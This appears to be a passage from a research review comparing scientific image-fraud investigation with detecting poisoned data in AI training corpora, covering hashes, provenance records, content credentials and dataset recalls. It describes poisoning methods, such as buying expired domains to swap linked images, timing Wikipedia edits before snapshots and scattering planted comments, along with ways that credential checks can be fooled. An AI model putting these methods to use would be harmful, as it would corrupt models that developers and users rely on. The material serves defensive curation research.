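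Combining a classifier with a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. The combination mainly saves money. Curators would need to test it on known poison before using it to decide which documents to restore.

Shared errors also determine how much work people have left. If a language model with the detector's error rates checked the 2.5 million alerts, and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 25,000 documents would remain. One person could read them in 420 hours, or about three months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.56, 1.4 million documents would remain, and the same person would need nearly 14 years. Reviewers could work faster by judging similar documents in groups, as reviewers did in the survey of prompt injections.

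People may be more useful for checking what a filter has deleted. Reading a random sample of 1,000 deleted documents would take about 17 hours. Reviewers could then compare its dialects and topics with those of the original corpus to see which kinds of writing the filter removes too often.

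## Can records of where data came from do what inspection cannot?

A journal can often settle doubts about a figure by asking for the original data, but a curator with 2.5 million flagged documents usually has nobody to ask. The nearest substitute is a provenance record, which someone makes when creating or collecting data to show where the data came from and what happened to them afterwards. Such a record can prove that an item has not changed, and sometimes who supplied it, but not that the item was trustworthy to begin with. A curator who accepts only data with records may also lose a lot of good data.

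### When editors ask for the originals

The original image of a western blot shows the whole membrane, the sheet that carries the protein bands, with a lane of marker proteins of known size. Published figures usually show only a strip of the membrane. With the full image, an editor can check that a band matches the expected protein size and that adjacent lanes in the figure were also adjacent on the membrane.

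Readers rarely see the unprocessed image of a blot. In *Blind spots on western blots*, Kroon, Breuer and colleagues (2022) examined 551 papers from leading neuroscience and cell biology journals and found that more than 90% showed only cropped blots. They found no unprocessed image of any cropped blot for 81% of the neuroscience papers and 92% of the cell biology papers. Only 7% and 2%, respectively, supplied full-length blots as supplementary material. The researchers who published the blots may still have had the originals.

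In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports that he handled 180 manuscripts as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain* and requested raw data for 41 of them before sending them to reviewers. In 21 cases, the authors withdrew the manuscript without providing any. He rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient, including seven whose raw data did not match the results in the manuscript. Only one of the 41 was reviewed and published.

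This doesn't mean that almost no authors can produce their data. Miyakawa asked only when results looked "too beautiful to be true", and he also asked for exact statistical values, which may have put some authors off. Others may have preferred a less demanding journal. In the American Society for Microbiology's pilot, by contrast, most authors resolved the problems with their images, although the society requested original data only when necessary.

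Fourteen of Miyakawa's 40 withdrawn or rejected manuscripts later appeared elsewhere, 12 of them in journals that require or recommend sharing raw data on request. He wrote to ask for the data behind one figure in each of those 12 papers. Ten requests got no reply, one was refused, and one yielded data for a single sample per condition instead of six. Readers who ask for data lack an editor's power to refuse publication. *Molecular Brain* decided that from March 2020 it would require authors, with some exceptions, to deposit their data before publication.

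If an image already shows discrepancies, the Office of Research Integrity lets investigators treat a missing original as possible evidence of misconduct. Curators can't reason this way about web pages, so they have to make their own record when they collect a page.

### When a link leads to something else

Records matter most for datasets that consist of links. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated image datasets that pair each link with a caption. Domain names are leased, so an address can pass to a new owner, who can then serve a different picture under the old caption.

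In May and August 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted those that no longer existed. They later added three newer datasets. For some of these datasets, the table shows the share of images on expired domains and whether users can check the images against cryptographic hashes (explained below).

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
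|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Already available |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Already available |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | Added after the team's warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added after the team's warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | Added after the team's warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | No, only perceptual hashes |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | No |
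| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | No |

Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. For $60 a year, someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the original ten datasets, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

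People still download these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, returned only "not found" errors, and counted a download when one internet address requested nearly all of the images on their domains. By this strict standard, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that a poisoner could have affected. *Theia* (2026) describes how its developers gathered 100,000 images from *Incidents1M*, a collection of disaster photographs, by using a list of links and moving on to another address whenever one was dead. Their software rejected incomplete files and error pages, but it would have accepted a complete picture of something else.

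To see what such a change could do, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. To look for real attacks, they also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M they found one such domain, but its new owner was a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with altered images and found no malicious case.

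### Checking each item with a hash

Duplicate removal uses hash functions to recognise identical documents. For security, curators need a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same result. The check has three steps:

1. When the maintainers collect an item x, they calculate its hash, H(x), and publish it next to the link.
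2. A user later downloads whatever is at that address, x′, and calculates H(x′).
3. If the two hashes differ, the user discards the file.

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for the whole example corpus would need only 8 gigabytes.

Publishing hashes does not help unless people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes for years, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. After the team's warning, the maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes. The team also added a verification option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

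That option is off by default. According to its manual on PyPI, *img2dataset* calculates a SHA-256 hash for every image but compares it with a published one only if the user asks. The manual recommends the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe", and warns that it will also discard some good images. Someone who downloads LAION-400M with the default settings therefore gets no protection from its hashes.

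The developers have a reason for their caution, because requiring an exact match would have removed 62% of the CC3M images that were still available in 2023. Only about 1% of the dataset had been on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the same links again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or recompressed the others, or replaced them with better versions.

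A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep far more of the images, but a poisoner can design an image to match it. Curators might do better to discard a changed image only if its domain has also changed hands. Carlini and colleagues combined these two kinds of evidence in their search for past attacks, and even with exact hashes they found only three suspect domains in CC3M among those with more than ten images. Nobody appears to have tested this combination as a defence. It would miss an image if the original owner, or someone who had broken into the owner's website, replaced it.

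### Fixing a whole corpus, and its history

Hashes for individual items are only as reliable as the list that contains them. If someone tampers with the list, or a maintainer gives different users different versions, every file can pass the check and still be wrong. Hashing the list produces a single number that identifies the entire dataset. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which presents a collection of photographs for detecting dog droppings, uses this idea. Each version's identifier depends on its exact contents, so altering any file produces a new identifier.

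Maintainers can then sign that number with a private key, which lets anyone confirm who published it. They can also have an independent service add the date. Carlini and colleagues also recommend keeping a public log of what maintainers distribute, like the logs that browser makers use to catch fraudulent website certificates. Users could then check whether they had all received the same dataset.

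A training corpus has also been through many processing steps since collection. For each step, curators could log the hashes of the input and output, the software version and its settings. Anyone with the same input could then repeat the step and check that the output's hash matched. The log would have to include every random choice, such as which copy of a duplicated document to keep. It should also list what each step deleted.

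*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) already proposed hashing and signing datasets, software and trained models, because statistical detectors inevitably miss some poison and raise false alarms. Reese and colleagues also recommend sourcing data carefully and checking where models came from, because they consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet outside datasets completely.

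But a signed snapshot also preserves any poison that was in the data when it was taken. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular copies of all its articles. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if Wikipedia copies an article before they get to it, the bad edit stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a poisoner could have got edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though limits on editing would have kept the number lower.

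They propose that Wikipedia hold each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. This would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch in time from 50% (with a five-minute wait) to 90%. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also protect about 90% of them from a badly timed edit, provided vandals did not repeat their edits. Both remedies depend on moderators who can recognise a harmful change, and Common Crawl has none.

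### Signed content credentials

Hashes and snapshots begin with the curator. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, wants records to begin with the creator. Its members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, and its standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest or content credential, to a picture, video or document. C2PA (2025) describes three components:

- **Assertions** are statements about the file. Every manifest must state what the signer did, such as creating or editing the file, and must include a hash that ties the manifest to it.
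- **The claim** gathers the assertions and links them to the signer.
- **The signature** shows whether anyone has changed the manifest since. To be trusted, the signer needs a certificate from an authority on C2PA's list.

If someone makes a picture from other pictures, the new picture's manifest can list the source pictures as ingredients, along with their credentials. Investigators who map copied images can usually tell only that two pictures share content, but a complete chain of credentials would also show which one came from the other.

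Few files have such a chain. The first consumer camera to sign its photographs, a Leica, went on sale in October 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, recompression and most uploads remove the credentials. A missing credential therefore does not indicate tampering. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) mentions a proposal to recover lost credentials with a perceptual hash or a hidden mark in the picture, which would bring back the weakness of approximate matching.

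Curation removes credentials too. By default, img2dataset resizes every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG file, so the hash in the manifest no longer matches the image. Curators who wanted to use credentials would have to check them before this step and record the result.

A valid credential can also be unreliable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the standard and found that programs that check credentials do not have to test whether a certificate is still valid. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one program still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The team also replaced the date on a signed image without detection, and changed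 the location recorded by a Google phone.

Other credentials fail even though nothing is wrong with the file. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. To prevent this, C2PA lets signers add a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires, but they have to remember to do it. Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that a later version of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but they still advise against relying on it for journalism or legal evidence.

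Curators can tolerate more errors than a court can, but if they examined signed images less carefully than unsigned ones, an attacker with one stolen key could get any number of poisoned images past them.

### What pixels alone can reveal

The alternative to patchy records is to work out an image's origin from the image itself. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proved an exact limit on how well this can work when someone may have edited the image to mislead the detector.

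Suppose a detector gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a camera photograph. Its robust gap is the average score of real photographs minus the highest average score that AI images can reach after editing. Yao showed that the largest gap any detector can achieve equals the smallest total variation distance between the real photographs and the edited AI images. For two distributions P and Q, this distance is

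TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum covers every possible picture x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no pictures in common.

Suppose only three pictures exist, A, B and C. Real photographs are A half the time and B half the time, while AI images are A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. Without editing, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6) = 0.6. The best detector accepts A and B and rejects C, so it accepts all the photographs and 40% of the AI images, a gap of 0.6. If editing can turn half of the Cs into equal numbers of As and Bs, the AI images become 35% A, 35% B and 30% C, and the gap shrinks to 0.3. If editing can change all the Cs this way, the gap shrinks to zero.

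A better algorithm, more training data or keeping the detector secret cannot overcome this limit, although secrecy can make the detector harder to attack. The theorem doesn't give the size of the limit for real cameras and AI generators. Yao's experiments show only that particular detectors failed. In the main test of a public detector, edited images scored higher on average than genuine examples of the category they imitated. A detector can still be useful for images that nobody has edited to fool it.

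The proof uses nothing specific to pictures, so the same limit should apply to text, though this is an inference. If it does, the distance is zero when planted comments read just like sincere ones, and no analysis of the wording could separate them. Any evidence would have to come from outside the text, such as which account posted it and when.

Researchers already use dates in this way. To test AI-image detectors on blots that were certainly not AI-generated, *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* used blots from 48 articles published in 2015, before AI-generated images became common. The date rules out AI generation but not older kinds of manipulation. At the rate Bik and colleagues found, one or two of those 48 articles would contain an inappropriate duplication.

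### An accurate record of a planted comment

Even a perfect provenance record would not reveal that a comment on a news page was poison. It would correctly give the page's address and the date, and prove that nobody had altered the text since. Likewise, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a credential can be valid even if it attributes an AI-generated picture to a human. C2PA itself says that credentials do not establish whether the information in them is true.

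The original data exposed the problem in Miyakawa's seven mismatches because they could contradict the manuscript. A web comment can't be checked this way, because its record contains nothing that could contradict it.

A record can still make a source accountable. Web documents come with their addresses, so TildeOpen's developers were able to exclude the Pravda network by its domains instead of having to recognise its articles one by one. This works for publishers with a stable identity, but not for a stranger who leaves a single comment on a respectable site, where the page's address would make the comment look more trustworthy.

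For data with no trusted source, Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement, for instance by accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. A poisoner would then need to control more sites. But curators would first have to establish that the sites were independent, which is difficult because one operator can use many host names, as the German spam operation did.

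### Documentation and disclosure

Some records describe a whole dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, an influential proposal from 2018, asks creators to answer standard questions about why they made a dataset, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. The answers can reveal risky practices, such as distributing links without hashes.

Even simple facts about datasets get lost as people copy and combine them. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, licence information was missing for over 70% of them, and the error rate for licence information was above 50%. The audit did not study poisoning, but a curator who cannot tell who licensed a dataset is unlikely to know who could have altered it.

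The law now requires some disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template includes a list of the web domains that supplied the most material, normally the top 10%. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a high-level description of training datasets.

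Such summaries could show outsiders that a company had used a large propaganda site, but they are far too coarse to expose 250 documents, which could be on small sites outside the top 10% or in the comments on a large one.

### What a curator would lose

How much data a curator would lose depends on the record required:

| Requirement | What it excludes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The crawler saves each item's address, date and hash | Changes after collection | A little storage |
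| Moderators correct a snapshot before its release | Bad edits that they notice in time | A delay, and the moderators' work |
| A file behind a link matches its original hash | Replaced files | 62% of the CC3M images still online |
| The creator has signed the file | Files from unknown creators | Probably most images and nearly all web text |

The first requirement takes so little effort that developers have no good reason to skip it. The last would exclude almost all the data developers now use, because most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, which nobody has signed. Wikipedia does keep a public history of every edit, but it makes up only a tiny part of Dolma 3.

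The loss would also be uneven. Companies and news agencies can afford signing equipment and staff to manage certificates, while someone who writes on a forum in a minority dialect probably has neither. Quality filters already remove too much of that writing. A rule that admitted only signed material would remove nearly all of it and still admit material from a poisoner who had bought a certificate.

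## Can one confirmed case lead investigators to the rest?

One confirmed case often leads image investigators to others, because problem papers tend to share authors, editors or pictures. When Bik and colleagues checked other papers by authors they had already flagged, 11.1% contained duplications, compared with 3.8% in their main survey. A curator who finds one poisoned document could likewise check other documents from the same website or account. But poisoned documents are much rarer than duplicated images, so a shared source would have to raise the odds far more to be equally useful.

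### Following the authors

Bik and colleagues took 559 of their 782 problem papers, each with a different first author, and screened 2,425 other papers by the same first and last authors. They found duplications in 269 of these. In 217 of the 559 cases (38.8%), at least one other paper was affected. An investigator following these authors would have to check about nine papers to find a problem, compared with about 26 without that lead.

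A few serial offenders don't seem to explain the result. If the 269 papers had been spread at random among the 559 cases, about 214 cases would have had at least one, which is almost exactly the number the team found. But the team checked only about four papers per case, so this is weak evidence about any one author.

The higher rate doesn't establish intent either, because a laboratory that keeps poor records will probably repeat its mistakes. Some of the difference may also come from closer scrutiny, since whoever screened the second set presumably knew why those papers had been included.

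### Testing 18,329 editors

An editor can connect papers that have no author in common. *PLoS One* names the editor who handled each article, which allowed Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, to look for editors who had accepted suspiciously many bad papers. The journal had published 276,956 articles, of which 702 had been retracted. The test had three steps:

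1. **Estimate the ordinary risk.** The team used each year's retraction rate as the chance that any given article from that year would be retracted.
2. **Compare each editor with chance.** A Poisson binomial test, which adds up many yes-or-no events with different probabilities, gave the chance that an editor with the same articles would have at least as many retractions through bad luck.
3. **Correct for the number of tests.** With 18,329 editors, a 5% cut-off could flag as many as 900 innocent ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which the probability is no more than 0.05 × k / 18,329. It flags everyone up to that rank, and on average at most about 5% of the flags should be false.

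The test flagged 22 editors, so the cut-off probability was about 6 in 100,000. Suppose an editor accepted 100 articles, each with the journal's average retraction risk of 0.25%. Four or more retractions would occur by chance about 13 times in 100,000, which is above the cut-off. Five or more would occur less than once in 100,000, so the test would flag an editor with five retractions.

The same test, applied to critical PubPeer comments, flagged 33 editors. The team then looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often, and some of these authors were editors themselves. In total, the team identified 45 editors, or 0.25% of all editors, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted. One group, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their manuscripts to one another.

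These percentages imply that about 6% of the articles the 45 editors handled were retracted, compared with 0.18% of the rest, a 33-fold difference. This difference overstates how well the method would predict problems in new papers, because the team chose the editors partly for their retractions. Even if retractions were random, some editors would have more than their share by chance.

Retractions also come in batches. More than half of the articles accepted by the 2020–2023 group were retracted with nearly identical notices, which described each as "one of a series of submissions". If the journal found one bad paper and then checked the others from the same group, its own investigation partly caused the concentration of retractions there. A fairer test would choose editors based on the retractions known by a certain date, then have examiners who don't know which editors were chosen check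 papers those editors accepted after that date.

The method also flagged 53 editors at ten journals from the publisher Hindawi. *Scale and Resilience in Organizations Enabling Systematic Scientific Fraud*, a conference abstract on the same work, adds 205 engineering conferences. In *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025), an executive at the publisher of *PLoS One* told Retraction Watch that the problem affects the whole industry. She said her journal became the example partly because it names its editors and lets anyone download its articles in bulk. Investigators can't use the method on a journal that keeps its editors' names private.

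### Following shared images and a false funder

Richardson and colleagues also used PubPeer reports to connect articles that shared an image. They kept only groups of at least 30 connected articles, which left 20 separate groups with a total of 2,213 articles and 4,188 links. The largest group had 622 articles. Software identified clusters of especially closely connected articles within the groups.

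If paper mills produce articles in batches from a stock of images, each cluster should be concentrated in a few years and publishers. The team measured this with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a cluster's articles from year or publisher i. H is zero if they all come from one and rises as they spread out. Nearly all the clusters were much more concentrated than chance would predict. This fits the batch explanation, but volunteers who find one bad paper may go on to search the same journal, which would produce some of the same pattern. Only 34.1% of the articles had been retracted.

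A shared phrase can also connect papers. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) describes an investigation that began in 2022, when an academic posted a plagiarism complaint on social media. The suspect paper thanked a funder, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, that did not appear in a standard registry of research organisations. A search for the name eventually led to 120 publications by 312 authors in 56 journals. An image search would not have found this case, but the invented organisation's name was easy to search for.

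### What paper mills sell

Checking an author's other papers works less well when the author bought a place on the confirmed one. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses that sell authorship, apparently in seven countries. The median price was $788 for the first author's position on an article and $420 for the fifth. Selling the first five positions at their median prices would bring in about $3,000. The researchers chose businesses whose advertisements were easy to collect, so these prices may not represent the whole market.

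People who buy authorship of the same paper may never have met, and their other work may be genuine. It would make more sense to follow the business that sold it to them, but these businesses make that difficult. Four of the seven never name the target journal. Mills are known to change an article's text after advertising it, and the article often appears in a different journal from the one advertised. One business learned that the researchers were monitoring its website and added 17,763 fake contracts to its 7,907 real ones. The researchers could tell them apart because the fakes had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

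Brokers also drop journals that become less useful to them. Richardson and colleagues' 2025 study tracked a broker that guaranteed publication in certain journals. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. The Scopus database later dropped 33.3% of the listed journals it had covered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of journals overall. The broker removed a group of the dropped journals from its list in May 2021 and replaced them. A list of bad websites would presumably go out of date in the same way.

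### The equivalent connections in training data

Each connection that image investigators use has a rough equivalent in a training corpus:

| In science | In a training corpus | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The account that posted a comment | Text extraction may drop the name, and one person can use many accounts |
| Journal or editor | The website, identified by its domain | The corpus may not include web addresses |
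| Paper mill | Several sites with the same owner or hosting | Unrelated sites often share a hosting company |
| Publication date | The first crawl that contains the text | Developers may have deleted the earlier crawls |
| Shared image | A shared passage | Duplicate removal may have deleted the other copies |

Even web addresses are sometimes missing. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that two of the five sources behind the CulturaX corpus lack reliable addresses. As a result, investigators can't group about a quarter of its Chinese-language documents by domain, although they can still connect them through shared passages.

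A connection to a confirmed case is useful only if the connected documents are poisoned often enough for a detector to work. Across the whole example corpus, the earlier detector, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would be correct in about one of every 10,500 alerts. About half of its alerts would be correct in a group where 1% of documents were poisoned, but that is 10,000 times the corpus's base rate. In the image-fraud cases, following authors from one paper to their others raised the rate of duplicated images about threefold, and the flagged editors had 33 times the retraction rate of other editors. If a connection raised the rate of poisoning 33-fold, only about one alert in 320 would be correct.

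Websites could be much better leads than authors or editors, because a poisoner who owns a site can fill it with poisoned pages. The prompt injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted were concentrated in this way, averaging 34 pages per affected host. An investigator who found one such page and checked the rest of its host would therefore have found 33 more on average, and often far more on the hosts with the most pages.

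Curators could also adapt the editor test to websites, though nobody appears to have tried it. Suppose a corpus draws on 25 million sites with 1,000 documents each, and one document in a million is poisoned. About one site in two million would have two or more poisoned documents by chance, which is about a dozen sites in the corpus. Only about one in six billion would have three or more by chance, so a site with three would stand out even after correcting for the number of sites. This assumes that curators searched all the sites equally hard. They would also first need confirmed cases, which are scarce.

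### Studies that group content by source

The largest study of this kind concerns state media, which is not necessarily poison. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched a database of state-owned and state-funded news outlets to their web domains, checked the domains by hand, and searched for them in the FineWeb corpora. They found 118 million pages, or 58 million after removing repeats across crawls. So grouping by domain is practical at full scale once someone has a reliable list.

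Carragher, Herdrich and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs*, looked at links between sites instead. They started with 193 sites in the Pravda network, and only 99 had a link to or from another of them. Someone who started from one site and followed only these links would have missed at least 94 others.

The team also measured how often the websites that linked to one site also linked to others in its group. In one cluster of Pravda sites, the average score was 0.81 out of 1, which suggests coordinated promotion. But shared links can be innocent. When the team counted websites that linked to at least two think tanks of the same kind, it found about 3,400 for a set of Kremlin-aligned "pseudo think tanks", 3,300 for European think tanks and 2,800 for American ones.

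Other methods start from a model's bad answer. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on AI coding assistants, describes one such method, RAGForensics, which retrieves files that might have caused a reported answer and checks them. It removes the confirmed bad files and repeats the search until all the remaining files appear harmless. This is close to how an image investigator works through an author's papers, except that RAGForensics chooses files by their similarity to the bad answer rather than by a shared source.

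None of these studies repeats Bik's follow-up for pretraining data. To do that, researchers would start from confirmed poisoned documents, follow one kind of connection at a time, and compare the rate of poisoning among the connected documents with the rate in a random sample.

### Innocent people in suspicious groups

Most items connected to a bad one may be fine. In 61% of Bik's cases, the team found no other problem paper, and about 94% of the articles handled by the 45 editors had not been retracted. Richardson and colleagues also flagged 88 editors for accepting unusually many papers within 30 days, which some consider a sign of a paper mill, but *PLoS One* had once encouraged its editors to work quickly.

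McIntosh and colleagues compared the publication records of the 312 Pharmakon authors before, during and after the network's active years. Some published steadily throughout and others only while the network was active, but the researchers warn that timing alone cannot establish intent. A connection to the network is therefore a good reason to examine someone's work, but not to accuse them.

### Countries and languages

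An author's country is a weak and unfair lead. In Bik's survey, the share of papers with authors in China was 1.89 times as high among the *PLoS One* papers with duplicated images as among all the *PLoS One* papers screened. The ratio was 1.93 for India, 0.60 for the United States and 0.26 for Japan. Since 4.3% of the *PLoS One* papers had duplications overall, the rate for China was about 8%, and Bik found no duplication in the other 92% or so. Checking other papers by authors who already had a problem paper raised the rate more, and that lead was based on the authors' own published work.

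*TildeOpen LLM* describes a broader approach to Russian text. Its developers still found pro-Russian propaganda after blocking known propaganda domains. They used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. They reasoned that the available text is one-sided because Russian law punishes people for expressing opposing views on some of these subjects. But a topic filter cannot separate propaganda from a Russian critic's reply to it. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums, and they did not test how the deletion affected the model.

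Removing sources can also take away a much larger share of the text in small languages than in large ones. State media made up 0.19% of English pages in the 2025 crawls that Li and colleagues examined, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 6.8% of Māori pages. All of those Māori pages came from outlets classed as editorially independent, so a rule against all state media would remove them needlessly. Limiting the rule to government-controlled outlets would still remove about 10% of the Uyghur text.

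Even that classification can change suddenly. In 2025, the database reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. This change alone raised the controlled share of American state-media pages in English from zero to 58%, because it also applied to pages published years earlier. Yet leaving small languages unfiltered is risky too. Graf and colleagues point out that a poisoner may find it easier to saturate a language that has little text online.

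### Poison on unrelated sites

Grouping documents by website fails if an attacker leaves 250 comments on 250 unrelated sites. Each site would contain one poisoned document among many genuine ones, and blocking all 250 sites would mainly punish their owners. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages that let anyone comment without an account. These flags could help curators decide where to look more closely, but they would not connect the comments to one another.

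Dates would help a little. Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls, so if all the comments first appeared in the same crawl, knowing which one would narrow the search about a hundredfold. In the example corpus, that would still leave only one poisoned document in 10,000. A shared account name or unusual passage could narrow the search much further. If every comment had different wording and came from a different account, finding one would barely help a curator find the other 249.

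## What happens after a problem is found?

By July 2025, journals had corrected or retracted 74 of the 243 problem papers that Aquarius and colleagues identified in research on bleeding around the brain. About two thirds of the papers had no public notice. Dataset maintainers can delete a bad item much faster than a journal can retract a paper, but they cannot delete it from copies other people have downloaded or from models already trained on it.

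### Corrected, retracted or left alone

Bik and colleagues checked 960 papers that *Molecular and Cellular Biology* published between 2009 and 2016. The table compares the outcomes for the problem papers with those in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*.

| Outcome | *Molecular and Cellular Biology* | Bleeding around the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Problem papers | 59 | 243 |
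| Corrected | 41 (69%) | 55 (23%) |
| Retracted | 5 (8%) | 19 (8%) |
| Expression of concern, or a notice that the publisher is investigating | Not reported | 12 (5%) |
| No action | 13 (22%) | At least 157 (65%) |

The retraction rates are almost the same, so most of the difference is in corrections. *Molecular and Cellular Biology* went through its own archive and reached a decision on every case. Aquarius and colleagues were outsiders writing to many journals. They also sent their reports over two years, the last in July 2025, so some journals had had little time to respond.

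Bik and colleagues calculated that as many as 35,000 papers in the literature might deserve retraction if the journal they studied was typical. That estimate is based on only five retractions, so the true share of problem papers that deserve retraction could easily be half or twice what they found.

A correction does not always fix the paper. Aquarius and colleagues found that 9 of the 55 corrected papers still had faulty images, either because the journal had missed some of the original problems or because new ones were found. Aquarius suggested to Retraction Watch that editors may accept replacement images without checking them, or that Imagetwin may have found the remaining problems only after its database grew. One journal replaced a figure without telling readers, then added a correction notice months later when the team complained.

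Meanwhile, other researchers keep using the papers. *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on 27 clinical trials with integrity concerns. These trials had been included in 88 systematic reviews or clinical guidelines and had changed the findings of more than half of them.

### Why journals are slow

Responsibility for one problem is often split between many journals. Wever told Retraction Watch that when three papers used the same image, one might be retracted, one corrected and one left untouched. A university is reviewing the work of one stroke researcher after Aquarius and Wever found possible duplications in nearly 100 papers across 38 journals. The journal *Stroke* has attached expressions of concern to its papers in that case and is waiting for the university's findings.

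Legal risk also makes publishers cautious, because a retraction is a public statement about named people. The publishers that answered Retraction Watch said they were still investigating or had to balance speed with thoroughness.

A publisher also has little to gain from acting quickly. It has to pay for the investigation, which took *Molecular and Cellular Biology* an average of six hours per published paper, while leaving a bad paper online costs it almost nothing. Aquarius and colleagues also raise the possibility that some editors have taken bribes from paper mills or cooperated with researchers who wrote problem papers.

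The people who report problems, many of them unpaid, have no power to speed up the response. Aquarius and colleagues had a research grant, but journals often did not tell them the outcome, and PubPeer's moderators removed some of their comments without explanation.

### The recall of LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023, the non-profit LAION withdrew LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion links to captioned images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had found that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. The case shows what happens when a public dataset has to be recalled, although it was not data poisoning, because nobody has suggested that anyone put the links there to change a model.

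In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, a search for similar images and automated classifiers. He validated 1,008 live links to abuse images, or about one in 5.8 million, which is rarer than poison in the example corpus. Investigators could find something so rare because child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, whereas curators have no such list of poisoned documents.

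To clean the dataset, LAION compared the image hashes it had calculated after Carlini and colleagues' warning with more than 16 million supplied by two child-protection organisations, and with others from Thiel (LAION, 2024). This produced 2,236 matches, many of them probably dead links, and nobody at LAION had to open an image. The hashes had been calculated as a defence against poisoning, but they also made it possible to remove other harmful images.

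LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. It had also removed every link that had both suspicious keywords and a very high score from a classifier for unsafe images. In all, it deleted about 65 million links, roughly 29,000 for every match, but this was only 1.1% of the dataset.

These extra deletions also made it safer to tell people what to remove. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the links that are no longer there. The comparison does not reveal which links were illegal, because they are mixed with tens of millions of others. The maintainers of a poisoned dataset could also delete extra documents, to avoid publicly accusing particular websites or showing a poisoner exactly which documents were detected.

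LAION complains that it learned of Thiel's findings from the press one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argues that researchers should notify a dataset's maintainers first. But 404 Media reported that public chats showed LAION's leaders already knew such images might be in their datasets.

### Copies and models that remained

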